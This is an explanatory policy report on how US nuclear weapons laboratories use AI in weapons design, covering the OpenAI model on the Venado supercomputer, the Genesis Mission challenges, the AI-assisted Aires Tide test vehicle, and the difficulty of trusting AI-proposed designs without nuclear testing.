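# AI-generated designs for nuclear weapons systems and how they might be governed

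## What does it mean for AI to design a nuclear weapons system?

A nuclear weapons system consists of a nuclear warhead, the vehicle that carries it to a target, and the parts that support, guide and protect them. Only a few governments have designed one, using large, secretive laboratories. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, develops and maintains the country's nuclear warheads, and it now uses artificial intelligence (AI) in some of that work. In June 2026, it announced that it had flown Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its laboratories developed with the help of AI (NNSA, 2026). A separate worry is that public chatbots might help a government or group without nuclear weapons to build one.

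"AI-designed nuclear weapon" can mean very different things, depending on which part of the system is meant, how far along the design is, and what the AI contributed.

### The parts of a weapons system

The Defense Department and NNSA share responsibility for US nuclear weapons. The Defense Department develops and operates the missiles, aircraft and submarines, and it writes the military requirements for both these vehicles and the warheads. NNSA designs, produces and maintains the warheads (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise*, 2025). Three national laboratories, called the "weapons laboratories" here, do the design work. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have historically designed the nuclear part of every US weapon. Sandia designs the non-nuclear components and makes the finished weapon fit the vehicle that will carry it.

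Official vocabulary makes finer distinctions than everyday speech. In the glossary of the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Handbook 2020* (2020), a submarine is a delivery platform, the missile it fires is a delivery vehicle, and the two together are a delivery system. The department also distinguishes warheads, which engineers must match to a particular missile or other carrier, from bombs, which don't need to be matched, but it then uses "warhead" for both, as do most writers on the subject.

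NNSA head Brandon Williams told a House subcommittee in his *Testimony Statement* (2026) that non-nuclear components make up "the overwhelming majority of a nuclear weapon". These components include power sources and microelectronics. A design task in a weapons programme may therefore concern the warhead, the missile, or a part whose engineering problems would be familiar to a satellite builder. It may also concern hardware that will never carry a nuclear charge, such as the test assemblies that the laboratories fly in place of real weapons. These assemblies produce no nuclear reaction, according to the trade newsletter Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026).

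If AI helped to shape a test vehicle or lighten a bracket, that is good evidence of its ability in aerospace engineering but rather weak evidence of its ability in warhead design, where the physics is harder and the data scarcer.

### From a requirement to a stockpiled weapon

A weapon begins as a military requirement, and NNSA's *Nuclear Weapons Life Cycle* (2022) sets out the seven phases that follow. In the first, a concept study, officials judge provisionally whether the weapon would be effective and would survive on its way to the target. They also consider trade-offs between the warhead and the vehicle, since a choice in one constrains the other. The second phase tests whether the concept is technically feasible and develops alternatives. The designers then refine the preferred option and estimate its cost and schedule.

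The third phase is full-scale engineering, in which teams build hardware, test it and compare the results with engineering standards. In the fourth, they turn the design into something factories can make, which includes designing the tools and the production line. The fifth covers production of the first units and testing of components as they come off the line. The sixth covers production in quantity, followed by years of maintenance and inspection, and the seventh covers retirement and dismantlement. NNSA follows a similar sequence when it refurbishes existing warheads, in which the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments, must authorise full-scale production in writing. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, condenses the whole process into three stages: initiation, development and production.

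Most of this work involves both simulation and experiment. Designers model how a candidate would behave, check the model against non-nuclear experiments, and change the design when the two disagree. Certification is the laboratories' formal judgement that the finished weapon will meet its requirements. Even after certification, the three laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command must assess the stockpile every year.

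A *design proposal* is a design that a person or machine has suggested but nobody has yet validated, built or certified. It belongs mostly to the first two phases, though a proposal to change a single part can come later. When AI "designs" something, it produces a proposal in this sense, and much work remains before a proposal becomes a weapon. The last new US warhead type to get from proposal to production was the W88, first produced in 1988. The next planned new design, the W93, should enter production in the mid-2030s, according to Williams.

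AI might not save much time if it speeds up only the early phases. Williams told Congress that the production complex lacks the capability and capacity to meet its expanded mission on time. Some of its uranium and lithium work still takes place in buildings from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. NNSA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 also suggests that production limits the pace, with $8.8 billion to modernise production and $910 million for advanced simulation and computing.

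There are two reasons to be cautious about that argument. First, the Department of Energy suggests on its page *AI* that AI could also help with manufacturing and certification, and that this might drastically shorten the time needed to field a new system. Second, NNSA has a faster route for urgent needs. Its Rapid Capabilities Team, set up in 2025, aims to demonstrate a novel system within two years and deliver a usable one within two more. Saving a few months on design would matter more on that schedule than in a programme that lasts well over a decade. Even so, the faster route would still take years to turn a proposal into a weapon.

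### Stockpile stewardship and the halt in testing

For most of the nuclear age, designers found out whether a warhead worked by exploding one. The United States conducted 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), and has conducted none since. In 1993 the Clinton administration set up the programme now known as stockpile stewardship, which uses computer simulation and non-nuclear experiments to maintain confidence in the warheads.

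Some of those experiments, called subcritical experiments, use real nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, the process that makes a nuclear explosion possible. The United States had carried out 34 of them by May 2024, and NNSA plans to reach three a year by the end of the decade. Scientists do much of the remaining work with computer simulations. NNSA's largest supercomputer, El Capitan, can perform up to 1.8 quintillion calculations a second.

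The legal basis for the US halt in nuclear testing is weaker than its long record suggests. A 1992 US law banned underground tests after September 1996 unless another country conducted one. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all done so, and the halt is now a voluntary moratorium that successive presidents have kept. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would ban all nuclear explosions, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The treaty has 188 signatures but has not entered into force because it still needs ratification by nine states, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification.

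The moratorium is also under more strain than it has been for years. President Trump has threatened to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries, after US officials accused China and Russia of conducting very low-yield tests. Nobody has independently confirmed the accusations, as Daryl Kimball pointed out in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and monitoring data on the alleged Chinese test of June 2020 are inconclusive. The threat has not yet led to a visible programme, and in April 2026 Exchange Monitor found no line for nuclear explosive tests in NNSA's budget request.

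The test halt explains much of the laboratories' interest in AI. They had already spent three decades replacing explosions with calculation, so a technology that speeds up calculation suits their work. The halt also creates the main difficulty in using AI, because machine learning needs data, and the most informative data, the results of full-scale nuclear explosions, stopped accumulating in 1992.

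### Three ways of using AI

The most familiar kind of AI is a chatbot, which uses a language model to answer questions that a person types. It may explain a concept, summarise documents or help with computer code. The answer may be wrong, so the person has to be able to spot errors as well as put the answer to use. Worries about public AI centre on chatbots, and the Department of Energy leads the US government's testing of advanced models for nuclear and radiological risk. Language models also have uses inside the laboratories. *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) foresaw models further trained on classified weapons data that could help staff trace the cause of a defect.

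A surrogate model is a narrower use of AI that estimates the output of a physics simulation without running the full calculation. To build one for a simulation that takes days, engineers run the simulation many times with different inputs, then train a machine-learning model on the paired inputs and outputs. Ahrens and colleagues reported surrogates up to a thousand times faster than direct simulation, with only a limited loss of accuracy. At that speed, designers can consider options that would previously have taken too much computing time.

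To achieve this gain, somebody must first produce the training examples, and Ahrens and colleagues put the usual number at tens of thousands to millions. Because a surrogate imitates a simulation, it will tend to reproduce the simulation's errors, and its estimates become less dependable for designs unlike those it learned from. Surrogates are therefore most valuable to an organisation that already has good simulation codes and experimental results to check them against, and much less useful to a newcomer with neither.

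An AI agent goes further, because it can carry out a series of steps towards a goal. In design work, it would propose a candidate, run a simulation or a surrogate, examine the result, revise the candidate and try again. A human engineer can do all of this too, but the agent can repeat the process hundreds of times without anyone choosing each step, and the engineer may see only the few candidates that scored best. The result is still a design proposal, and its score is only as reliable as the simulation used to calculate it.

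These uses can overlap. An agent may call on a surrogate for quick estimates, and an engineer may give it instructions through what looks like an ordinary chat window. It still matters which use a claim concerns, because the human role differs so much. A designer using a surrogate normally decides what to try, while one using an agent may decide only what to aim for and what to keep. In 2023, when AI agents were far less capable than they are now, Ahrens and colleagues wanted the laboratories to restrict AI in high-consequence decisions to validated solutions, or to keep a person in the loop, until they had resolved questions about its trustworthiness. When NNSA announced Aires Tide three years later, Williams spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly at the center", a phrase that doesn't specify how much of a long automated search a person would review.

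### Two kinds of proliferation

Specialists distinguish *vertical proliferation*, the growth or improvement of existing nuclear arsenals, from *horizontal proliferation*, the spread of nuclear weapons to states or armed groups that don't have them. AI could plausibly contribute to both, but in different ways.

Nuclear-armed states already have the experts, factories, test records and nuclear material. AI could help them explore more designs and move faster, and the US programme is already heading in that direction. Williams told Congress that NNSA would no longer define itself solely as a stewardship organisation and would concentrate on producing weapons. The agency is running seven warhead modernisation programmes at once, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). A Senate committee's defence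 bill, which had not become law by early December 2026, would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons. The same committee has asked NNSA for a briefing on its use of AI in weapons design. Competition is also part of the motive, as Ahrens and colleagues listed outpacing rival nations' programmes among the benefits they expected from AI.

A newcomer to nuclear weapons may lack experienced designers and reliable simulations, and public AI might fill some gaps in its knowledge. The relevant measure is *uplift*, the ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what other available sources already provide. A model that repeats a textbook provides little uplift, even if the conversation looks alarming. Software also cannot supply the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs for its chain reaction.

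Surrogates and agents could also contribute to the second risk, and chatbots to the first. A small nuclear power that wants better warheads might benefit from public models as well as from its own codes, and a government starting a secret programme could have far more money and talent than a terrorist group. Still, the two risks call for different remedies. Filtering a public chatbot does not affect a weapons laboratory that runs its own models on a classified network, and a treaty between nuclear powers would not stop a private group from questioning a chatbot.

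### Design is not launch

Much of the public argument about AI and nuclear weapons is about whether software should have any part in detecting an attack, advising a leader or ordering a strike. Those decisions involve weapons that already exist, and a leader might have only minutes to make them. Design, by contrast, takes place years earlier, and tests and reviews can reveal mistakes long before anyone deploys the weapon. A promise to keep a human in charge of launch would not limit the use of AI to design warheads.

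An error in an AI-assisted design could weaken human control over a nuclear weapon even if AI had no part in the decision to use it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the President authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. Engineers have to plan for that from the earliest design phase.

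## How are nuclear weapons laboratories using AI in design?

The US weapons laboratories have run a commercial AI model on a classified supercomputer since 2025, but they keep most details of its role in weapons research secret. They have also used AI to design much of a flight test vehicle, which is not a warhead. The government has published plans to use AI agents in designing nuclear weapon components and complete systems.

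### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos has been comparing people with machines since the Manhattan Project. In 1943, the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman set IBM punch-card machines against a team of people with desk calculators. The people kept up for two days, then tired and fell behind, according to Joshua Keating's April 2026 Vox article, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, sees today's AI as a continuation of that history. "AI is just another way of doing computers," he said in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

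The laboratories are now adapting to language models that private companies developed for ordinary customers. In the past, governments often steered research towards their own needs, and commercial uses followed. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that on AI "we find ourselves not in a leadership role".

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, on Venado, a new supercomputer. The laboratory would then move Venado to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Los Alamos and OpenAI had already worked together on AI safety and on assessing an earlier model. Staff across the national laboratories were also using OpenAI's models for hundreds of purposes, including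 designing new materials.

Little of the announcement was about weapons. Its examples of what the partnership might achieve ranged from treating disease to protecting the power grid. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* reported that the stated focus was reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. That description could cover much stockpile work, but few readers would have taken it to mean designing new weapons.

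In May 2025, OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the company's servers. The laboratory needed its own copy because its Venado supercomputer has no connection to the wider internet.

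By late August 2025, o3 was running on the classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the model would support national security work, including research into how plutonium ages and into guardrails against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then NNSA's acting head, said the agency was using AI to analyse diagnostic data, optimise experiments and run its facilities better. The laboratory said the move to the network took place "earlier this year", while Vox placed it in August. Both gave the same purpose, but Vox said more plainly that the move allowed staff to use the machine for weapons research.

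The move also cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. Partly for that reason, Los Alamos is getting two more supercomputers designed for AI, called Mission and Vision, one for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science. Keating heard that both would start up in the summer of 2026. That July, NNSA (2026) still described them as planned and named Hewlett Packard Enterprise as the builder.

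### What a visitor could see

When Keating visited in January 2026, officials did not let him query the model. They told him scientists type queries to it on their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, said demand had been overwhelming from the start and that he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

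The staff described AI as a way to improve weapons as well as check them. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, wondered whether it could help find an explosive that is less likely to go off by accident, or components that are cheaper, easier and safer to make. Keating's visit is good evidence that weapons staff have o3 and like it, but he did not report any weapon component that it had helped to design, so the visit is weak evidence of its effect on designs.

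The model may have less information about nuclear weapons than its place on the classified network suggests. Vox says that it now has access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear data, but Grider also showed Keating a library of magnetic tapes so sensitive that the laboratory keeps their contents off any accessible network. OpenAI had also finished training o3 before delivering it, so secret test results could affect its answers only if staff included them with a question, connected the model to a database that held them or trained it further on them.

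Much of what Keating saw on Venado was ordinary simulation. Grider said his staff could give a simulated weapon a "disease", meaning a defect, and then "blow it up 1000 different ways". Laboratories did this long before they had language models. A language model might help a scientist write the code or interpret the results, but the simulation still calculates the physics.

Earl Lawrence, the AI office's chief scientist, said the laboratory would have to be deliberate about training the next generation, because AI can now do much of the routine work through which junior scientists used to learn their craft. This matters more at a weapons laboratory than in most workplaces because, without nuclear tests, the laboratories depend heavily on the judgement of experienced staff, which takes years to acquire.

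### From chatbots to agents

The laboratories are also building AI agents. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Meet URSA* (2026) describes a set of agents that suggest hypotheses, plan experiments, run simulations and analyse the results. The software is open source, so people outside the laboratory can use it.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has developed agents that install, run and repair programs on supercomputers, according to its *AI at LLNL*. Its researchers have also built a system that uses camera images to measure a 3D-printed part layer by layer, and demonstrated it on a part too large for a conventional scanner. The laboratory's *Breaking the ICE* describes an earlier project that combined AI with the El Capitan supercomputer to optimise designs for fusion experiments.

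Public descriptions of these tools show that the laboratories have working versions of the basic method, in which software proposes a design, simulates it and tries again. They don't show that warhead designers rely on the tools, which have uses well beyond weapons. The approach is also spreading. In December 2026, Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science, said the department was already deploying AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a broader network (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*).

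### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform that would link the national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools, and compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. Vox put the initial funding at $320 million. By July 2026, the programme involved more than 15 agencies and more than $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

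Most Genesis projects are civilian, on subjects such as chronic disease and the electricity grid. But Scientific American counted seven on nuclear weapons and national security among the 26 "challenges" that the Department of Energy published in February 2026. The department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes four that concern the US arsenal and the facilities behind it, and three that concern nuclear threats from elsewhere.

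The challenge closest to weapon design aims to better connect the laboratories that design weapons with the factories that make them. The department says the handoff between the two is slow and inefficient. It proposes a "nuclear security enterprise twin", a set of linked computer models covering both design and production. Surrogate models would estimate how a design behaves, other models would represent the factory, and agents would adjust the design and the manufacturing plan together. The stated goal is to deliver new weapons systems "in a fraction of the traditional time and cost".

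This plan partly addresses the objection that faster design won't help much while production lags. If software can identify a part that will be hard to make, designers can change it before the factory wastes months on it. But software won't replace ageing buildings or supply trained machinists. The plan also includes an "AI-integrated Certification Environment", which would extend AI's role from proposing designs to helping approve them, where errors would be harder to tolerate.

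Another challenge is to turn eight decades of nuclear records into usable data. The archive covers classified experiments and weapon tests as well as unclassified research, and much of it exists only as handwritten notes, printed reports and photographs. AI would read these records, convert drawings into a form that simulations can use and link them to the results of past tests. This may be the most valuable of the seven challenges for machine learning. The United States stopped producing full-scale test data in 1992, but it can still recover more data from earlier tests. Lin told Scientific American that there was "no doubt" interesting material in the archive that nobody had found. The records will also have gaps and inconsistencies that digitisation cannot repair.

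The department also wants to get more out of its experimental facilities, which have limited capacity and long queues. AI would schedule experiments, adjust them while they run and compare the measurements with simulations. Los Alamos, for example, has X-ray machines that film imploding mock materials without any nuclear explosion. If each experiment yields more information, designers can check their simulations more often, which would help them whether or not AI had proposed the design.

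The last of the four arsenal challenges concerns safety rules and paperwork. Language models and agents would read the requirements for hazardous facilities, draft safety analyses and produce work plans, and the department expects this to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. It calls the current policies "mostly well-intended" but no longer compatible with the urgency of its mission. That is a judgement about how much caution the facilities need, which AI cannot make for the department. A model could help staff find the right rule faster, but it could also make it easier to approve an analysis that nobody has read closely.

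One of the three outward-facing challenges would combine radiation readings, intelligence reports and simulations to help emergency teams respond to a nuclear incident in hours instead of days. Another would search satellite images and other data for signs that someone is smuggling or diverting nuclear material or building a weapon. The third would speed up tracing nuclear material or the debris from an explosion to its source. None of these is weapon design, though tracing debris can involve reconstructing the device that produced it.

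Arguably eight of the original 26 challenges concern nuclear security, rather than seven, because another covers materials for "strategic deterrence", the government's term for the role of its nuclear forces. In that challenge, the department wants AI to help develop and approve materials for the nuclear arsenal. AI agents would devise and test new ways of purifying plutonium, and pass only the best to scientists for review.

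### The plans become more explicit

In July 2026 the list grew to 33 challenges, and FedScoop noted that the design of weapon components was among the new ones. The Department of Energy's revised list, *Genesis Mission*, describes a joint effort with the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, that would use AI models and agents to speed up the design of "conventional and nuclear weapon components and full systems". The White House summary also has "systems" in its heading for this challenge, but the work it describes is on components. The difference is important because designing a better bracket or casting is much less ambitious than designing a complete weapon.

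Under the plan, agents would handle many of the steps between a requirement and a tested design. They would turn requirements into simulations, plan informative tests and rank the results so that experts see the most important first. Engineers and physicists would watch and steer the process, and the software would record the reasons for each design choice. A second July challenge covers many of the same topics in experiments, design and production, and states that weapon professionals will remain responsible for "high-consequence technical judgment".

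The department says these methods will cut development time for components and systems "from years to months". That may be realistic for some components, but for a complete nuclear weapon it is hard to reconcile with NNSA's other plans, since even the agency's fast-track team allows about four years to deliver a usable system. The claim is best read as a goal, because the department offers no completed weapon project as evidence for it.

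The Institute for Progress' *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* summarised one aim of the original list as "deploying more and better nuclear weapons". Lin placed the nuclear work between using AI to fix the grammar of a memo and putting it in charge of launching weapons, which he said nobody was proposing. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who once worked at Livermore, pointed out that much of the civilian research also has military uses. He suggested spending some of the Genesis money on cybersecurity and countermeasures against dangerous discoveries.

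Public research awards are a poor guide to how much of this work is under way. The government selected 278 Genesis projects in July, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is leading ten early-stage ones in fields such as fusion, biology and quantum technology. Warhead design is not among the fields it lists, but the laboratories would have good reason to keep that work off a public list. The best public evidence of AI in an actual nuclear weapons design project comes from a vehicle that the laboratories chose to publicize.

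### Aires Tide

Aires Tide is a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would undergo on its way to a target. Engineers need these measurements because a weapon's parts have to survive the journey. The vehicle is a demonstrator, and the laboratories do not plan to produce it in quantity. In June 2026 they displayed a full-size version on the National Mall in Washington.

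Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives the fullest official account of how the laboratories use AI in design. Sandia, Los Alamos and Livermore developed the Aires Tide test vehicle with the Kansas City National Security Campus, an NNSA site that makes non-nuclear weapon components. The team used AI to design the vehicle's internal shape and structure, including where to put sensors and electrical parts. AI also helped them find designs that could withstand heat and mechanical stress. Livermore contributed AI methods for arranging the payload, along with modelling and simulation.

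SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering* describes how a Sandia team led by Daniel Turner connected an AI model to its engineering simulation tools. An engineer could then ask, for example, for a structure that would hold the payload in a certain place and keep it from getting too hot. The AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered the engineer several options. Engineers had previously set up and compared such cases by hand, which Turner said could take up almost all of their time.

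This is close to the agent described earlier, with a person setting the goal and choosing among the results. That person has to trust that the software searched sensibly and didn't discard a better option. The risk is modest for a test vehicle, because the engineers can build the chosen design and see whether it holds together.

El Capitan at Livermore modelled heat flow and vibration, and NNSA says that another computer, Venado, also contributed to the design. SIGNAL Media lists "OpenAI Version 3" among the tools, which probably means the o3 model on Venado. That would fit *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (Williams, 2026), which says the team used a leading commercial model, licensed to the laboratories with safeguards configured for national security work. The model ran on classified computers with no outside connection, so only the government could see its output.

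3D printing made it practical to build what the software proposed. The team printed the body as seven nested pieces at the same time, then reassembled them. Sandia says the printing took less than six days, and Turner said four or five. He said commercial partners could not print it at the size and speed the team needed. Manufacturing equipment was therefore an important part of the achievement, and a better AI model would not have provided it.

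Turner said that one of the team's difficulties was getting laboratories in different places to communicate and share design files. This suggests that the department is right to worry about handoffs between its sites, and that some of the possible savings could come from better file sharing, with or without AI.

The flight tests took place in May 2026 at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah. A balloon carried the vehicles to about 32,000 feet and dropped them, and sensors recorded shock and vibration during the fall. NNSA called both tests successful, though the vehicles were scaled-down versions and the team recovered only one of the two. Sandia describes the vehicle dropped on May 19 as half scale.

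These drops usefully tested stability and instruments, and gave the engineers data for improving the design. They were a much weaker test of how the full-size vehicle would withstand the flight it is meant to measure, because an object dropped from the height of an airliner moves far more slowly and heats up far less than a warhead returning from space.

### How much faster and cheaper was it?

NNSA says that Aires Tide was "15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing". These figures have become the main public evidence that AI can transform weapons development, but no calculation has been published for either.

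Sandia's dates imply that the work went about five times faster than usual, rather than seven. The lab reports that researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in the five months between October 2025 and March 2026, a process that it says would normally take about two years.

Even a fivefold speedup may be too high an estimate if the comparison includes flight testing. Aerospace Testing International reported that engineers had designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle in five months, but the same article dates the drops to May, about two months after that period ended. The project took between seven and eight months from the beginning of October to the drop on May 19, about three times faster than a two-year project. If the usual two years don't include a flight test, the fairer figure is still about five.

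NNSA may have been comparing the time and cost of making a vehicle that had already been designed. Its statement refers to traditional *manufacturing*, and Deborah Frincke, a deputy director at Sandia, said the laboratories were "producing these vehicles in weeks, at 15 times lower costs than traditional methods". If so, the figures mostly reflect the value of 3D printing and are weak evidence about AI, whose main contribution came earlier.

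The cost figure is harder to check than the speed because there is no public budget to compare it with. Turner told SIGNAL Media that the laboratories had data from similar work and could make the comparison, but the article includes no numbers. The full cost would include the engineers' time, the use of two expensive supercomputers, the licence for the AI model and the earlier prototypes. Leaving these out could make the vehicle look far cheaper than it was, especially if the laboratories had already paid for the computers.

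The older projects may also have had to meet stricter requirements. Aires Tide was a showcase that had senior attention and did not need to meet the requirements for a product in regular use. If the two-year figure comes from vehicles that went through formal qualification, some of the time saved came from skipping that work. Turner said the laboratories had already put AI-assisted design "into production", but Sandia describes Aires Tide as a concept demonstrator "and not for production".

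A better test would give comparable teams the same requirements and the same printers, and let only some of them use AI. Without such a test, nobody outside the project can tell how much of the improvement came from AI, how much from printing and how much from a small team with strong support. The project was still probably considerably faster than usual. Sandia's own dates support a speedup of three to five times, which would be impressive for a government engineering project.

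The dates also make it unclear how much Genesis contributed. NNSA says it "leveraged Genesis to develop, design, and demonstrate" the vehicle, and calls it the first tangible demonstration of the platform. But the work reportedly began in October 2025, the month before Trump signed the order. The o3 model had been running on Venado since August, and El Capitan was already in service. Genesis may have brought money, attention and closer cooperation after the project began, and officials may have been preparing the programme before its launch. But the laboratories already had the essential tools, so Aires Tide is better evidence of the value of those tools than of the value of Genesis.

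It is even weaker evidence about warheads, since the problems the team solved were ordinary aerospace engineering problems. Williams nevertheless argues that the vehicle matters mainly because its method could be used for future systems, and he says that the government will use Genesis "to improve warhead designs". That is an official statement of intent from an administrator who is also arguing for new kinds of nuclear weapons.

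### Other nuclear-armed states

US officials often point to rivals to explain why they need AI, but their public statements reveal little about how those rivals design weapons. The Department of Energy justifies its July plan for weapon components by citing "adversaries' clear intent to accelerate their own weapon development", but doesn't name the adversaries or offer evidence. Williams names Russia and China, and says that the United States is in a "capabilities race" with them in advanced science and manufacturing. An agency seeking support for its own programme has an obvious reason to stress the competition. Neither statement shows that Chinese or Russian designers use AI on warheads, and neither concerns the United Kingdom or France, which are US allies.

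All four countries probably have a motive to use surrogate models. None of them has openly carried out a nuclear explosion since the 1990s, so they too have to maintain their warheads with simulation and non-nuclear experiments. Surrogate models are most useful to laboratories that have experienced designers and old test results to check a model against, and these countries have both. At least one of their laboratories has probably tried them.

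The four would not benefit equally. Russia inherited the records of more than 700 Soviet tests, while the United Kingdom and China each carried out only a few dozen. A country with fewer test results has less data to train and check a model. It might also have a stronger reason to try, if it hopes that AI can make up for some of the missing data.

Motive and means don't show what a laboratory is doing or how far it has got. An official announcement or budget document linking AI to warhead work would be fairly strong evidence. A weapons laboratory's research paper on AI for fusion or materials would be weaker evidence, since it would show that the staff have the skills but not that they have applied them to a weapon. The same caution applies to Livermore's fusion work and the agents at Los Alamos, and the United States has been unusually keen to publicise its progress.

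## Can a design proposed by AI be trusted without a nuclear test?

The laboratories would have good reason to trust an AI-generated warhead design if it stayed close to weapons that the United States tested before 1992. The further the design departed from those weapons, the less the old test results would help, and the more the laboratories would have to rely on simulations that nobody could check against a real explosion.

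### How laboratories vouch for a warhead today

Designers start with the records of past tests. If a simulation reproduces the measurements from many old explosions, designers have some reason to believe its results for a similar weapon. They also run experiments on parts of the problem. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studies how weapon components behave by setting off explosives inside a sealed building, and in fiscal year 2025 it ran its 200th such experiment there. The lab's National Ignition Facility fires lasers at tiny targets to reach temperatures and pressures like those in a nuclear explosion. In one experiment in April 2025, according to Williams, the target released about four times as much energy as it received. GAO notes that many of the facilities for such work are decades old.

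None of these experiments reproduces a complete weapon, so a simulation still has to connect the results, and the laboratories want that simulation checked independently. Livermore and Los Alamos formally review each other's weapons as part of a yearly assessment, which Livermore completed for the 30th time in fiscal year 2025.

Federal law also requires experts to challenge the results. Under the current text, as reproduced by the legal website Counsel Stack, the head of each weapons laboratory must set up a "red team" that includes experts from both of the other laboratories. The law also allows, but does not require, NNSA to create "dual validation teams", in which experts from the other design laboratory do their own calculations and experiments. These teams have access to all the underground test data.

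By December 1 each year, the three laboratory heads and the commander of US Strategic Command must report on the weapons they are responsible for. They must state whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test and, if so, why nothing else would resolve it. They must also list tests that are unnecessary but might be useful. The reports go unaltered to the President by February 1 and should reach Congress by March 15, always in classified form.

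The annual assessment covers only weapons already in the stockpile, so a new design has to be certified first. The closest thing to a precedent is the W87-1, a missile warhead that Livermore calls the first modern one made entirely of newly manufactured parts. The laboratory plans to certify it without a nuclear test and expects the first unit in fiscal year 2033. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that certification without a test works for a radically different weapon, because new parts can follow an old design.

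### Why unfamiliar designs are the hardest to predict

Surrogate models are less dependable when they extrapolate, which means predicting results for designs unlike those in their training data. Many different curves can fit the training examples equally well but diverge beyond them, and the training data give little basis for choosing the right one.

Suppose engineers train a surrogate model on thousands of simulated shelf brackets, all fairly thick. Among these brackets, strength falls smoothly as the metal gets thinner, and the surrogate fits that trend. Below a certain thickness, however, a bracket buckles and its strength drops sharply. No bracket in the training set buckled, so the surrogate extends the smooth trend and predicts that a flimsy bracket will be strong enough. Its reported confidence may also be high, because estimates of a model's uncertainty often depend on the same examples.

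The engineers can fix this easily by running the full simulation on some thin brackets and adding the results to the training set, but this works only if the simulation includes buckling. If it doesn't, the surrogate will keep making the same mistake however many simulations they add, and the engineers will discover it only when they load a real bracket until it fails. That test might take an afternoon, but the equivalent for the nuclear part of a warhead is a nuclear test.

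Because there are so few test results, Ahrens and colleagues expected much of the training data to come from simulations. They also proposed building physical constraints into the models, which should rule out some absurd answers but can't supply physics that nobody has measured.

Novelty is also part of AI's appeal. Ahrens and colleagues hoped that it would find "optimal, non-intuitive, component designs". But a design that surprises experts is more likely to lie where examples are scarce, and the experts' own judgement will probably be weaker there too. Engineers can instead confine a search to the range of past experience, where a surrogate may be very dependable, if they are willing to give up some of the more original results.

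### The winner of a long search

Even a model that is right on average can mislead engineers if they use it to choose the best design. Suppose an optimiser, a program that searches for the design with the best score, compares 1,000 versions of an ordinary bracket. Each version has a true strength score of 100, but the optimiser has only estimates to compare. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds of them fall between 95 and 105.

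The optimiser chooses the version with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest of 1,000 will on average be about 3.24 standard deviations above zero. The winner's predicted score is therefore about:

100 + (3.24 × 5) ≈ 116

When the engineers build the bracket, it scores 100. The whole exaggeration came from choosing the version with the highest predicted score, because the estimation method was not biased towards high scores. The exaggeration grows as the optimiser compares more versions. The winner's predicted score would be about 108 with 10 versions and about 124 with a million. An agent that can examine far more designs than a person will therefore overestimate its chosen design by more, unless its estimates also become more accurate.

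Real searches are more useful than this because some designs are better than others. If the true scores also had a standard deviation of 5, the winner would have a predicted score of about 123 and a true score of about 111. The optimiser would have found a good bracket, but the predicted improvement would be about twice the actual one.

An independent check solves much of the problem. In the original example, a second team could estimate the winner's strength by a method whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Its estimate would average 100, even if its method were no more accurate than the first. But if half the variance in each method's errors came from a shared flaw, the second estimate would average about 108. The selection error would also return if the team checked 20 finalists and reported only the best result, which would average about 109. The final check should therefore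 use new evidence on a design the engineers have already chosen.

A second laboratory can do its own calculations for a warhead, but both design laboratories learned from the same US tests and may have inherited some of the same assumptions, so their calculations could share flaws. Physical experiments provide more independent evidence for the parts of the weapon they cover.

Errors in the surrogate are easier to catch because the laboratories can check its finalists with full simulations. Livermore says its El Capitan supercomputer can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution, so the laboratories have little excuse for accepting a finalist on a surrogate's score alone.

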